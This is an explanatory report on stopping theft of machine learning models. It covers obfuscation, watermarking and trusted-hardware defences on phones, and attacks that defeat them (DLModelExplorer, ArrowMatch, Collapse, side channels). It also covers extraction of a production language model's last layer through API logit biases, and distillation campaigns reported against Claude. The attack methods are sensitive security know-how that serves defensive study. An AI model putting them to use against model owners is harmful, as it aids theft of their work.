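Zhou, Chen and colleagues showed in *DynaMO* (2024) that this protection fails once an attacker runs the model. Their attack tool, DLModelExplorer, intercepts the library as it loads each layer's weights, which must be correct by then. To find the extra layers, it makes one layer at a time copy its input straight to its output. If the model's final answer stays the same, the layer is a decoy. The tool recovered 98.76% of the weights, taking 5 to 20 minutes per model. A layer's weights counted as recovered only if every value differed from the original by less than 0.0001.

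DynaMO, the defence that Zhou and colleagues propose, keeps the weights wrong even while the model runs. It multiplies the weights of one layer by a random number a and divides those of a later layer by the same number. If W₁ and W₂ are the weights of two successive layers, and b₁ and b₂ are constants that the layers add, then:

W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂/a)(aW₁x + ab₁) + b₂

Suppose both constants are zero, the first layer multiplies by 3, and the second multiplies by 5. An input of 2 becomes 6 and then 30. With a = 0.5, the first layer multiplies by 1.5 and the second by 10, so the same input becomes 3 and then 30. An attacker who watches the model run sees two wrong weights and a wrong intermediate value. The correction is part of the second layer's weights, so there is no separate correcting step to intercept.

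Most image models apply a simple non-linear function between layers. A common one, ReLU6, turns negative values into 0 and values above 6 into 6. DynaMO scales values by a factor *a* between 0 and 1, so the scaling cannot push a value over the limit of 6 too early. A later layer can then divide by *a*, apply the limit again and obtain the right result. DynaMO also gives some of the decoy layers a share of this scaling, so the model gives wrong answers if an attacker removes them. DLModelExplorer identified only 0.5% of the decoys.

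Zhou and colleagues tested both forms of obfuscation on ten models, including one from a skin cancer app:

| | Original | ModelObfuscator | DynaMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights recovered, average | Not applicable | 98.76% | 52.52% |
| Weights recovered, skin cancer model | Not applicable | 100% | 51.72% |
| Memory, average | 58.4 MB | 72.8 MB | 74.8 MB |
| Memory, skin cancer model | 34.6 MB | 54.9 MB | 58.5 MB |
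| Time per input on a phone, average | 73.9 ms | 74.3 ms | 74.8 ms |

On average, DynaMO uses 28.1% more memory than the original, but most of the increase comes from the older obfuscation it builds on. The percentage increase is larger for small models. The skin cancer model needs 69% more memory, though this is only 24 megabytes.

The drop to 52.52% overstates the protection against copying. That figure counts only the *original* weights the attacker recovers, but the equation above shows that the scaled weights produce the same outputs. An attacker who captured all the scaled weights, along with the operations that connect them, would have a working copy. DynaMO is more useful against someone who wants to study the model, for instance by searching for layers identical to those of a public model it was derived from.

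Even this benefit may be limited for fine-tuned models. Zhou and colleagues describe the scaling as hard to detect "unless attackers know the original weights". Attackers do know the original weights of any layer that a developer has left unchanged from a public model. Dividing that layer's extracted weights by the public ones would give the same number every time, which reveals the scaling. The test also used an attack designed for the older obfuscation, and the researchers did not try to reconstruct models from side channels such as memory and processor use.

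### Native code and app-specific keys

Another approach removes the model file. *Model-less Is the Best Model* (2024) introduces CustomDLCoder, which automatically translates a model into C++ code that the developer compiles into the app. An attacker then has no model file to find or open with standard software, and the developer can protect the code with existing techniques for ordinary programs. But the developer has to build and ship native code for the phone's processor instead of a portable file.

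Huang and colleagues' survey gives no extraction rate for CustomDLCoder that would allow a comparison with DynaMO. The REDLC tool can rebuild models from the output of TVM, a widely used model compiler, but that doesn't show it would work equally well on CustomDLCoder's output. Whether or not it would, the weights are still in memory whenever the app runs the model.

Hua, Li and Wang's *MMGuard* ties a model to one app. It uses a secret chosen by the developer to generate an array of pseudorandom numbers, K, with the same shape as a layer's weights, W. The app ships with W − K instead of W. When the model runs, the app generates K again and adds it back. Someone who copies only the model file gets a model that runs but gives poor answers. In one example from the paper, the stolen copy classified a photo of a table and chairs as a purse.

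The app also computes a fingerprint of the model file at startup and stops if the file has changed, which protects against altered models as well as stolen ones. These checks add 449 milliseconds to startup on average, and the extra arithmetic adds at most 3% to each inference.

Hua and colleagues report that MMGuard automatically protected 37 of 58 apps. In their survey, Huang and colleagues give 37 of 43 for the version published in 2021. The early version failed on unusual file formats, operations it didn't recognise, and models without convolutional layers, which are the layers it modifies and are found mainly in image models.

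MMGuard's weakness is that the app must be able to unlock its own model. Hua and colleagues recommend storing the developer's secret in protected hardware or on a server, but the app still needs K on the phone to restore the weights. An attacker can read W from memory after the addition, or use the approach of Ren and colleagues and let the app supply the key. An attacker who repackages the app can also try to remove the fingerprint check, because the check is part of the code they are modifying.

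### Why software alone cannot keep the model secret

Under all of these defences, the protected model g must match the original model f, at least approximately, on every input that a legitimate user might provide. The device holder has everything needed to compute g, so they can run it on any inputs they like, record each intermediate step and, if they can capture the complete program, copy g without recovering f. Huang and colleagues similarly conclude that the parts hidden by obfuscation must still combine into the original function when the model runs, which exposes information that an attacker can recover.

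Obfuscation and app-specific keys, like encryption, mainly deter attackers who collect models in bulk. They may not delay a targeted attack for long, because attackers can reuse a tool such as DLModelExplorer once somebody has written it. For the skin company, obfuscation is probably still worth the few dozen megabytes of memory it uses.

### Watermarks

Watermarking is meant to give a model's owner proof after a theft, not to prevent it. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *THEMIS*, call model theft from phones "theoretically unsolvable" without system-level protection such as a TEE. They also note that many app developers lack the expertise to watermark a model during training, so their tool, THEMIS, is meant for app stores, which would add the watermark to finished apps.

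THEMIS extracts the model from the app, rebuilds it in a writable form, changes selected weights and puts it back. The method closely resembles TYPHON, and Yujin Huang was the lead author of both papers. The watermark is a harmless backdoor. For example, a photo with a small square in an inconspicuous place might produce an answer that only the store knows to expect. The store keeps a database of these trigger images and their expected answers. When it suspects another app contains a stolen copy, it sends the triggers to that app and checks the results, without needing to read the weights.

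This evidence is stronger when an unrelated model is less likely to give the same answers. If an unrelated model had a one in ten chance of matching the expected answer for each trigger, independently of the others, its chance of matching at least eight out of ten would be about one in 2.7 million.

In tests on three common model designs, the watermark produced the expected answer more than 80% of the time. THEMIS watermarked 327 of 403 apps from Google Play (81%). Many of the failures were due to unknown decryption methods or to protections against repackaging, which prevent both attackers and the store from modifying the app. A cooperating developer could presumably give the store a version without these protections.

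The watermark can make a model less accurate. Huang and colleagues' survey reports a loss of up to 12.76% when the app has no list of labels for THEMIS to use. A loss of that size would be hard to accept in an app that checks for melanoma. The developer could avoid this case by giving the store the labels.

Reusing the model can also damage the watermark, even if the thief doesn't know about it. Huang and colleagues list conversion to another framework, encryption, and changes to how the new app handles inputs and outputs as possible causes. For example, if the new app crops each photo, it may cut off the square. If it reports only "see a doctor" or "no action needed", the store may not be able to tell which answer the model gave. Hua and colleagues add that, for some watermarks, attackers can forge a competing signature or weaken the original watermark by training a new model on the stolen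 one's answers.

Ownership checks also require a suspect app that the store can query. They could catch a competitor who sells the skin company's model in a public app, but not a fraudster who keeps a copy at home to prepare misleading photos.

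## Trusted hardware on the phone

All the software defences leave a working model in memory, where the device holder can read it. A trusted execution environment (TEE), the shielded part of a processor, could prevent this. Running a model in a TEE used to be very slow, and several of the shortcuts researchers took to speed it up exposed the weights again.

### What TrustZone gives a model owner

Many phones have a trusted execution environment (TEE) called TrustZone, a feature of Arm's processor designs. It gives the processor two states, secure and non-secure. Android and its apps run in the non-secure state, while a small separate operating system and a few trusted applications run in the secure one. Software can switch between the states only through a special instruction that calls a monitor program. As *TZ-LLM* explains, a memory controller also protects up to eight continuous regions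 of memory from non-secure software, and further controls stop other components, such as the graphics chip, from copying those regions. Someone who jailbreaks the phone takes over Android but still can't access the secure memory, because Android can't access it.

*Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes how to load a model safely into a TEE. The TEE sends the company's server an attestation, and if the server accepts it, the two establish a decryption key that never leaves the TEE. The phone then downloads the encrypted model, and the TEE decrypts it.

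With this protection, someone holding a phone with the skin app would have only black-box access, like a customer of the cloud version. They could still try to imitate the model by collecting its answers, a risk that designers of these systems generally accept. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *No Privacy Left Outside*, count a defence as successful if the device holder learns no more than someone who sees only the predicted labels. Assuming that users see only labels is reasonable for many image apps. The researchers checked 24 popular apps, and all of them showed only the label, not the model's confidence. A language model's answers reveal more because they are whole passages of text.

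### Why whole models ran slowly

In older work, running a whole model inside a TEE could make it up to 50 times slower. Zhang and colleagues measured a similar gap on a desktop computer with SGX, Intel's TEE. Three image models processed between 1.6 and 7.7 images per second inside it, compared with 103 to 495 on an unprotected graphics processor (GPU). An app that analyses live video needs to process about 30 images per second.

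Most of the delay comes from losing access to the GPU. TEEs were designed for small jobs such as checking a password, and their software usually runs only on the main processor. Phones also have a neural processing unit (NPU), a chip specialised for AI arithmetic, but ordinary apps need it for tasks such as improving photos. Giving the secure side its own complete copy of the NPU's control software would add about 60,000 lines to the trusted code on the hardware that *TZ-LLM* examines, and any of those lines could contain a flaw. Handing the NPU back and forth would also take 32 milliseconds each time.

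Memory is the other difficulty. An 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 takes up about 8 gigabytes even after compression, and phones have at most 24 in total. Reserving that much secure memory permanently would leave too little for other apps. The phone could instead claim it only when needed, but TrustZone can protect only a few contiguous regions, so the phone would first have to move other apps' data out of the way.

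*TZ-LLM* reports the delays from doing all this naively on a small test computer. Starting the model took an extra 11.6 seconds, including up to 4.2 seconds to clear the memory and 0.9 seconds to decrypt the weights. The main processor then took 164 seconds to read a 512-token prompt. An NPU would have been 12.5 times faster, taking about 13 seconds.

### Keeping only part of the model in the TEE

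To use the GPU again, researchers began to split models. The TEE holds the part they consider sensitive, and the GPU, which the device holder controls, runs the rest. Zhang and colleagues reviewed papers published between 2018 and 2023, found five ways of choosing the sensitive part, and attacked one design of each type.

Their attacker downloads a public model with the same structure as the target and copies into it whatever weights the defence leaves outside the TEE. The attacker then trains this surrogate model on the app's answers to a small number of queries, fewer than 1% of the number of training examples, and uses the surrogate's confidence on a given image to guess whether that image was in the training data (membership inference). For comparison, the researchers also ran the attack with the whole model inside the TEE, so that the attacker had only the public model and the app's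 answers.

In their introduction, Zhang and colleagues report that the surrogates were 3.76 to 3.92 times as accurate as in this fully shielded baseline, against 4.24 times with no protection at all. Membership inference was 1.16 to 1.28 times as accurate, against 1.36. The detailed results, averaged over three image models and four datasets, are somewhat worse for the defences:

| Design | Part inside the TEE | Stealing accuracy, relative to full shielding | Membership inference, relative to full shielding |
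|---|---|---|---|
| DarkneTZ | Last layer | 3.92 | 1.28 |
| Serdab | First four layers | 4.03 | 1.34 |
| Magnitude | The largest 1% of weights | 3.91 | 1.25 |
| SOTER | A random 20% of layers; scales the rest | 3.76 | 1.16 |
| ShadowNet | Non-linear steps; disguises the other layers | 4.28 | 1.39 |
| No protection | Nothing | 4.28 | 1.39 |

The model-stealing figure for ShadowNet seems to be a mistake, since the twelve individual results average 3.98. ShadowNet still offered very little protection, and the attacker could recover 95% of its disguised weights.

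The ratios are large partly because the baseline is weak. The attacker's surrogate for ResNet18, a common image model, was right 15% of the time on a 100-category task when the whole model was in the TEE. It reached 70% against DarkneTZ and 79% against SOTER, while the unprotected model scored 82%. An attacker who could send many more queries would do better against full shielding, and the ratios would shrink. In membership inference the baseline is 50%, or random guessing, so SOTER's ratio of 1.16 means the attacker guessed correctly about 58% of the time.

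Moving more of the model into the TEE helps, but Zhang and colleagues found no reliable way to predict how much is enough. When they shielded the last layers of AlexNet, an older image model, 39% of the computation had to be inside the TEE on one dataset and 100% on another. Averaged over all the tests, the four adjustable designs needed between 82% and 95% of the computation inside the TEE to protect against theft as well as full shielding does, which leaves little for the GPU to speed up.

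### Dividing the model before training it

All five designs split the model after it has learned from private data. Fine-tuning adjusts weights throughout the model, so every layer contains some of the private information, and any layers left outside the TEE expose part of it. The attacker can approximate the layers inside the TEE with those of the public model, because fine-tuning usually changes most weights only slightly.

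Zhang and colleagues' alternative, TEESlice, divides the model before training it on the private data. It uses a public model as a backbone, leaves its weights unchanged, and adds small pieces, called slices, that connect nearby layers. Only the slices are trained on the private data. A pruning step then removes the least important slices while the model keeps at least 99% of the original's accuracy. When the model is used, the slices run in the TEE and the GPU handles most of the backbone. Anyone who copies the backbone from the GPU gets only a model that is already public.

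The activations passing through the GPU still need protection because they depend on the private slices, so TEESlice hides them by adding random numbers. Suppose a backbone layer multiplies its input by 3, and the input is 5. The TEE adds a random 8 and sends 13 to the GPU. The GPU returns 39, and the TEE subtracts 3 × 8 = 24, which it computed in advance, to get 15. In the real system, the numbers wrap around at a large prime, like hours on a clock, so a masked value reveals nothing about the original. The TEE can also detect false answers by comparing a random combination of the GPU's outputs with a value it can compute with little work.

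On average, TEESlice did only 5% of the computation inside the TEE. Membership inference was no better than guessing. Model-stealing accuracy was 1.23 times the baseline, and when the researchers gave the attacker up to 30,000 queries, they found no statistically significant difference from full shielding. The protected models lost almost no accuracy, whereas eNNclave, an earlier design that kept the public layers and trained only the last layer privately, lost 34% on average.

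TEESlice processed 41 to 86 images per second on the desktop, on average 18 times as many as when everything ran in the TEE. This is fast enough for live video, though slower than an unprotected GPU. The GPU's work on the backbone took 3% of the time. Running the slices, moving data in and out of the TEE, and computing non-linear steps inside it took up the rest. A phone, with a different TEE and a weaker GPU, could give quite different results.

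The skin company is a good candidate for this method because it starts from a public image model, but it would have to retrain its model. A company whose base model is secret has no public backbone to use. *TZ-LLM* criticises TEESlice for requiring changes to the model and for leaving weights outside the TEE, though the second objection matters less when those weights are already public.

A more recent design returns to dividing the model after training, but chooses the sensitive part more carefully. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *TensorShield*, score each block of weights by how much training changed it and by how differently the private and public models distribute their attention across an image. They then simulate a theft and protect enough of the high-scoring blocks to keep the surrogate's accuracy within about one percentage point of full shielding. (This team is separate from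 the Sun and colleagues who wrote ModelXRay.)

TensorShield ran up to 25 times faster than designs that protect every layer, and 5.85 times faster on average. Huang and colleagues report that choosing the blocks requires 23 minutes to 1 hour 25 minutes of measurements on the target hardware beforehand. The privately trained weights it leaves exposed are safe against the attack the researchers simulated, but a better attack might extract more from them, as Zhang and colleagues' attack did from the earlier designs.

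### Disguising the weights that leave the TEE

Another approach, especially common for language models, disguises the weights and then has the GPU do all the heavy multiplications. A layer has to compute the product XW, where X is the activations entering the layer and W is its table of weights. The TEE disguises W as W′ = O(W), where O is a secret transformation. The GPU computes XW′, and the TEE undoes the effect of the transformation to recover XW.

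The TEE must be able to undo the disguise with much less computation than the multiplication takes. This rules out the most obvious solution, which is to add a random table R to the weights. The GPU would return XW + XR, and the TEE would have to compute XR to subtract it, which takes as much work as computing XW. Designers therefore use transformations with a simple structure, which attackers can exploit.

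Two of the cheapest transformations shuffle the columns of W and multiply each column by a secret number. The following example has two columns of two weights each. The TEE multiplies the first private column by 2 and the second by 3, then swaps them:

| | First column | Second column |
|---|---|---|
| Public base model | (10, 20) | (30, 10) |
| Private weights W | (11, 20) | (30, 11) |
| Disguised weights W′ | (90, 33) | (22, 40) |

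For an input of X = (1, 2), the correct result XW is (51, 52). The GPU returns (156, 102). The TEE divides these numbers by 3 and 2 to get (52, 51), then swaps them back to (51, 52).

The device holder sees only the last row of the table, but can download the first. Multiplying a column by a positive number makes it longer or shorter without changing the direction in which it points, and swapping two columns doesn't affect their directions either. The cosine of the angle between two columns a and b measures how closely their directions agree:

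cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of their entries, and |a| is the length of a. A cosine of 1 means the columns point the same way. The disguised column (90, 33) has a cosine above 0.999 with the public column (30, 10), but only about 0.73 with (10, 20). The other disguised column, (22, 40), has the opposite pattern, which reveals the swap.

The attacker can then approximately undo the scaling by giving each disguised column the length of its public partner. The results, (10.8, 19.6) and (29.7, 10.9), are within about 2% of the private weights. Matching is easier in real models because their columns have hundreds of entries, which makes unrelated columns much less likely to point in similar directions.

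ArrowMatch, an attack that Wang, Dong and colleagues published in 2025, uses this method. The same team proposed a defence, ArrowCloak, which adds a random multiple of a secret column to each column of weights before scaling and shuffling them. This changes the columns' directions, so direct comparison with the public model no longer works. Huang and colleagues report that ArrowCloak took 46% longer to run than a version without the disguise, and that recovering the correct results took about 41% of the total time.

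### How Collapse removes several disguises at once

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, showed that ArrowCloak and several similar defences share a weakness. (They are a different team from the Zhou and colleagues behind DynaMO.) They reduced seven published schemes to combinations of four cheap transformations:

W′ = (W + S + L) D Π

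S changes a small number of individual weights. L is a low-rank mask, which changes every column but only along a few secret directions. D multiplies each column by a number, and Π shuffles the columns. Zhou and colleagues proved that any combination of these transformations that is practical to compute can take this form, whatever their order and however often they repeat, so stacking more of them gives a designer nothing fundamentally new.

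Their attack, Collapse, needs at least four versions of W′ made with different keys, which are the secret numbers behind each disguise. Many systems supply these versions because they change keys regularly. The attack then proceeds in three stages:

1. It matches the columns of different versions. If two blocks of columns come from the same original columns, the combined block contains fewer independent directions than if they don't. By exchanging one column at a time and counting again, the attacker finds out which columns belong together.
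2. It identifies the few directions that L affects and removes the mask.
3. It compares the remaining columns with those of the public model to find their original order and approximate lengths. Weights that fit the public model unusually badly are probably ones that S changed, and the attack replaces them with the public values. Finally, the attacker fine-tunes the result on a small set of labelled examples, at most 1% of the size of the original training set.

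Zhou and colleagues tested the weight transformations used in five published defences, as well as all four transformations combined. They used three language models and one image model, each with between 86 million and 1.54 billion weights. The attacker's surrogate models had an average accuracy of 89.97% to 90.63%, depending on the defence. An attacker with full access to the weights reached 91.11%, and one who fine-tuned the public model without seeing any private weights reached 62.51%.

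An attacker who skipped the recovery and used the disguised weights directly got only about 40% accuracy. A stolen copy's low accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a defence works. NNSplitter, for instance, alters about 0.002% of the weights and keeps the correct values in the TEE. Huang and colleagues report that this reduces a stolen copy's accuracy to 10%, but Collapse restored models with this type of protection to 90.54% accuracy on average.

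The experiments covered classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, but not writing long answers. The largest model tested was about half the size of the smaller of Apple's two on-device models. More importantly, the attack relies on the protected model being derived from a public one, as the skin company's is. If a company trained its base model from scratch and kept it secret, an attacker could still remove the low-rank mask by comparing versions, but would have no public columns to compare against to find the original order and scaling.

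### Why changing the keys can help the attacker

Designers change the keys regularly so that attackers cannot collect many observations made under the same key. With these disguises, frequent changes can help attackers, because each version hides the same weights differently and a part hidden in one version may be visible in another.

BERT-Base, one of the language models tested, has columns of 768 numbers. The mask L typically affects only two directions of each column, leaving the other 766 independent directions free of this mask. The next key hides a different pair, so an attacker can use one version to fill in what another hides. Keeping the same key would prevent these comparisons, but would again allow the attacks that designers introduced key changes to stop.

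In most of their analysis, Zhou and colleagues assume that L, D and Π change while S stays the same. They also outline a version of the attack for systems that change S as well. This version detects the altered weights by repeating the column comparisons on small random sets of rows, but they give no measurements for it.

They also propose a fix that mixes the rows and makes each visible column a mixture of two original columns, so that no visible column has a single counterpart in the public model. Against this defence, Collapse produced surrogates with an average accuracy of 62.23%, about the same as the baseline without access to the weights. However, the researchers did not adapt the attack to the new defence, and they explicitly make no claim of general security. ArrowCloak had also withstood the attack it was designed to stop. Although the average was close to the baseline, the surrogate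 for one language model on one task was 1.31 times as accurate as the baseline, which may mean that some information still leaked.

The prototype is also far from practical. It took 903 milliseconds to process one of BERT-Base's 12 blocks, and the GPU's calculations took about 5 of those milliseconds. ArrowCloak took 923 milliseconds in the same setup, so most of the delay comes from moving data and recovering results in an unoptimised program, not from the new fix.

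Mao and colleagues' Amulet uses fuller random mixing on both sides of the weights. This is practical because the GPU runs the entire disguised model and the TEE handles only the input and the final output, instead of correcting the result after every layer. Inference took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as with an unprotected model. Mao and colleagues also give a mathematical proof that the disguised model reveals nothing about the original weights. If the proof's assumptions hold in the finished software, this is much stronger evidence than survival against known attacks. Zhou and colleagues did not test Amulet.

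### Shielding a whole language model

Newer systems run the whole model in the TEE and give the TEE access to the NPU, which avoids having to decide which weights are safe to expose. *TZ-LLM* is the best documented. Because a language model uses its weights in a fixed order, the system can allocate memory for the next layers, read them from storage and decrypt them while the processor works on the first ones. If the phone has memory to spare between queries, the system keeps the first layers ready so that the next query can start immediately.

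*TZ-LLM* also divides the NPU's control software between two drivers. A driver of about 1,000 lines inside the TEE starts each secure job, while the full driver stays outside the TEE and handles scheduling and power. The full driver decides when the NPU is free but cannot read what the NPU computes for the TEE.

The first token arrived 76% to 91% sooner than in a simple TEE version without these improvements. Compared with running the model outside the TEE, the first token took 5.2% to 28.3% longer to arrive, and later tokens came 1.3% to 4.9% more slowly. The unprotected version also loaded its weights while computing, so the slowdown would probably be larger relative to an app that keeps its whole model in memory.

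A user might hardly notice these delays, and the skin company would not have to retrain its model or guess which parts were sensitive. FlexServe also shares the NPU between the secure and ordinary sides, and it can protect memory in small pages instead of large continuous regions. ASGARD gives a phone's accelerators similar protection through virtualisation, which lets one computer run several isolated operating systems.

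App developers can't add such systems on their own. *TZ-LLM*'s prototype runs on an Orange Pi, a small single-board computer, with a modified version of the OpenHarmony operating system. It changes the TEE's software, the NPU driver and the way the phone allocates memory. Phone and chip makers normally control all three, so the skin company could not include those changes in an app.

Huang and colleagues point out that protecting many different models would require coordinated support for their file formats, software libraries and processors. They add that phones still have no widely adopted system that protects models without extra work by app developers. Apple or Google could more easily build one for their own models. Chips with larger secure memories and protected GPUs exist, but Mao and colleagues note that they are mostly for data centres.

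Putting more software in the TEE also creates a new risk. The protection in *TZ-LLM* depends on the secure operating system, the small NPU driver and llama.cpp, the program that runs the model. An attacker who found a flaw in llama.cpp might be able to read the weights from inside the TEE.

### Leakage through power, radio signals and caches

A chip's power use varies with each calculation, the changing currents produce faint radio waves, and its use of shared memory affects the speed of other programs. Side-channel attacks use these effects to infer what the chip is computing. They are a particular concern on phones because the device holder can open the phone, attach instruments and repeat the same query thousands of times. *TZ-LLM*, TEESlice, TensorShield and Collapse's proposed fix all exclude side channels from their security claims.

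Huang and colleagues describe a power attack by Liu and Wang that needs no malicious code on the target device. The attacker runs known open-source models, records their power use with a monitor, and trains a classifier to recognise each model's structure from its power trace. The classifier then infers the structure of an unknown model from the power the victim device draws.

An attacker can also learn about a model through the cache, a small, fast memory that several programs share. In a method called Prime+Probe, the attacker's program fills the cache with its own data, waits while the model runs, and then measures how long it takes to read the data back. Slow reads show which parts of the cache the model used. DeepCache applies this method to models that a compiler has turned into program code. Compilers arrange a model's calculations to suit the cache, so the pattern of cache use reveals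 the types of layer and their settings.

A leak of the model's structure alone makes little difference to the defences in this section. Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker already knows the structure, and a fine-tuned model usually has the same structure as the public model it was tuned from. A leak of the weights is much more serious. DeepSteal, published in 2022, recovers weights using Rowhammer, an effect in which rapid, repeated access to one row of a memory chip disturbs the rows next to it.

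TrustZone is also vulnerable to physical attack, because it controls which software may read the secure memory but doesn't encrypt the contents. Someone with the equipment to read the memory chip or its connection to the processor could obtain the weights without breaking into the TEE. *TZ-LLM* excludes this attack and leaves defending against it to future hardware. GuardiaNN, another TrustZone design, keeps the model encrypted in main memory and decrypts parts of it only in the small memory on the processor chip.

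Few measurements have been published for phones. Huang and colleagues' survey, from July 2026, lists only two side-channel attacks on phone models, the power attack and DeepCache, and gives no success rates for either. It lists none that use radio emissions. One defence is masking, which mixes random values into a calculation so that power use no longer depends on the secret data. According to a 2024 survey that Tsiatsikas and colleagues summarise, masking is too demanding for microcontrollers, the tiny processors in sensors and household devices. Phones have far more computing power, but a language model already uses most of it, and masking would add work to every calculation it protects.

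## How cloud models are copied through their answers or stolen from servers

If the skin company decides that phones are too exposed, it can keep its model on a server and send back only the result. A competitor then has no file to unpack and only black-box access, the same access that a perfect TEE would give someone holding the phone. But the competitor can still send photos and record the answers, which all depend on the weights.

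*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two goals for someone copying a model through its answers. An accurate copy does about as well as the original on some task. A high-fidelity copy gives nearly the same output as the original on every input, including those the original gets wrong. Attackers can make high-fidelity copies of small models. Published attacks on large language models have recovered little more than one layer, so competitors aim for accuracy.

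### Solving for the weights

Logistic regression is one of the simplest models in common use. It multiplies each of its d inputs by a weight, adds a constant, and converts the sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β))

Here x is the list of inputs, w is the list of weights and β is the constant. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed that an attacker who sees p can reverse the last step:

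ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + β

The attacker chose x and received p, so each query gives one linear equation. There are d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 queries are enough, as long as no equation follows from the others.

Suppose the skin company offers a simple risk score with two inputs, the size of a mole and how much it has grown, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A competitor sends three queries:

| Inputs | Probability returned | ln(p / (1 − p)) | Equation |
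|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.0474 | −3 | β = −3 |
| (1, 0) | 0.2689 | −1 | w₁ + β = −1 |
| (0, 1) | 0.1192 | −2 | w₂ + β = −2 |

The weights are therefore 2 and 1, and the constant is −3. The competitor can now calculate the score for any mole without paying for another query.

In tests on public datasets, Tramèr and colleagues extracted logistic regression models with 41 queries on average and 113 at most. At Google's prices then, this would have cost less than ten cents. The number of queries depends on the number of weights, so a model trained on a million expensive records is no harder to extract than one with as many weights trained on a hundred.

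The equations for a neural network are not linear, so the attacker has to search for weights that fit the answers. For a small network with 2,225 unknowns, 11,125 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original on 99.96% of test inputs. A decision tree classifies an input through a series of yes-or-no questions. To copy one, the researchers used the confidence value in each of the model's answers to recognise which branch an input had reached, and then varied the inputs to find the questions. They extracted two trees from BigML, a machine learning service, with 1,150 and 4,013 queries.

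Rounding the answers may do little to prevent copying. If the skin company rounded its probabilities to two decimal places, the competitor would calculate weights of 1.95 and 0.95 and a constant of −2.94. For a mole with both inputs at 1, the copy would give a risk of 49% instead of the original's 50%. Leaving out the probabilities altogether is a stronger defence. Tramèr and colleagues needed up to 100 times as many queries without them, though their copies still matched the originals on more than 99% of possible inputs.

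### Recovering the last layer of a language model

These methods don't scale to large language models, which have far more weights and more complicated layers. Carlini and colleagues therefore worked backwards from the output.

The last layer of a language model gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, by multiplying a list of h internal values by a table of weights, W, with one row for each token. The model then converts these scores into probabilities. The number h, called the model's width, is usually in the thousands, while GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens.

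For example, suppose a model has three tokens and a width of two, and the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). If the internal values are a and b, the three scores are a, b and a + b. The third score is the sum of the first two for every prompt, so someone who collected many outputs would notice that each contains only two independent numbers and conclude that the width is two.

For a real model, the attacker sends n prompts, where n is larger than h, and puts the resulting scores into a table Q with one column per prompt:

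Q = W H

H holds the unseen internal values. The number of independent columns in Q, called its rank, is then h in practice. Rounding errors make this count unreliable, so the researchers used singular value decomposition, a standard method that measures how much the data varies in each independent direction. The measured variation drops sharply after the hth direction. The position of this drop gave the correct width to within one for five of six models with public weights. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, the attack gave 757 instead of the nominal 768, and the researchers found that the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

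The same decomposition yields the last layer, but only in the form W G, where G is an unknown h × h matrix. No set of queries can determine G completely. For example, doubling every weight in the last layer and halving every internal value would leave the outputs unchanged.

No commercial service that the researchers knew of returned all the scores. OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities) for the five likeliest tokens, and let customers add a bias to the scores of chosen tokens. The attacker could add a large bias B to four tokens to push them into the top five, next to the token R that was already the likeliest. If y is a returned log-probability and z is the original score, then for each biased token i:

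zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B

Each query thus revealed four scores relative to R. With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues attacked five of its models:

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of extracting the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
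| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct. The interfaces to GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 had the same weakness. Both companies changed their interfaces before publication to block the attack or make it more expensive. The researchers suggest forbidding requests that combine a bias with log-probabilities, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive. They also suggest adding small random values to the last layer so that the model appears wider than it is.

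The attack recovers only a small part of a model. In the 7-billion-weight version of Llama, the last layer has 32,000 × 4,096 weights, or about 2% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover the layers below, because they are non-linear. They also saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) describes how the shape of the outputs can also reveal a narrow layer just beneath the last one, though this is still far from a working copy of the model.

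### Training a copy on the answers

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. A competitor could send 100,000 unlabelled photos to the skin company's server, save the diagnoses and train its own model to reproduce them. The labels would cost $50 at 50 cents per thousand queries, the minimum price that Google set in 2016 for customers who sold access to their models.

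With language models, the student reads a prompt x and the teacher's answer, a series of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

−Σ log q(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), summed over every token of the answer

where q is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token. This requires nothing from the provider except text. Removing log-probabilities from the interface doesn't prevent it, and the provider can hardly remove the text, which is what customers pay for.

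Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. The teacher's reasoning is most valuable to the student's developer because it shows the student how to reach a solution, not just the result. Providers therefore hide or summarise the reasoning, and attackers try to get the full version. A teacher can also grade the student's attempts, and the developer can use those grades to train the student further.

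AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. According to *How to catch a distilled model*, no specific law prohibits distilling someone else's model, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forbid customers from training competing models on the outputs of their models.

### The campaigns reported in 2026

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it told US senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges since April, as reported by Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*. The numbers had grown again by September, when Anthropic's *Detecting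 and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described campaigns by seven companies, five of them with counts:

| Accused company | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Reported in February | Over 13 million |
| Moonshot AI | Reported in February | Over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | Reported in February | Over 150,000 |
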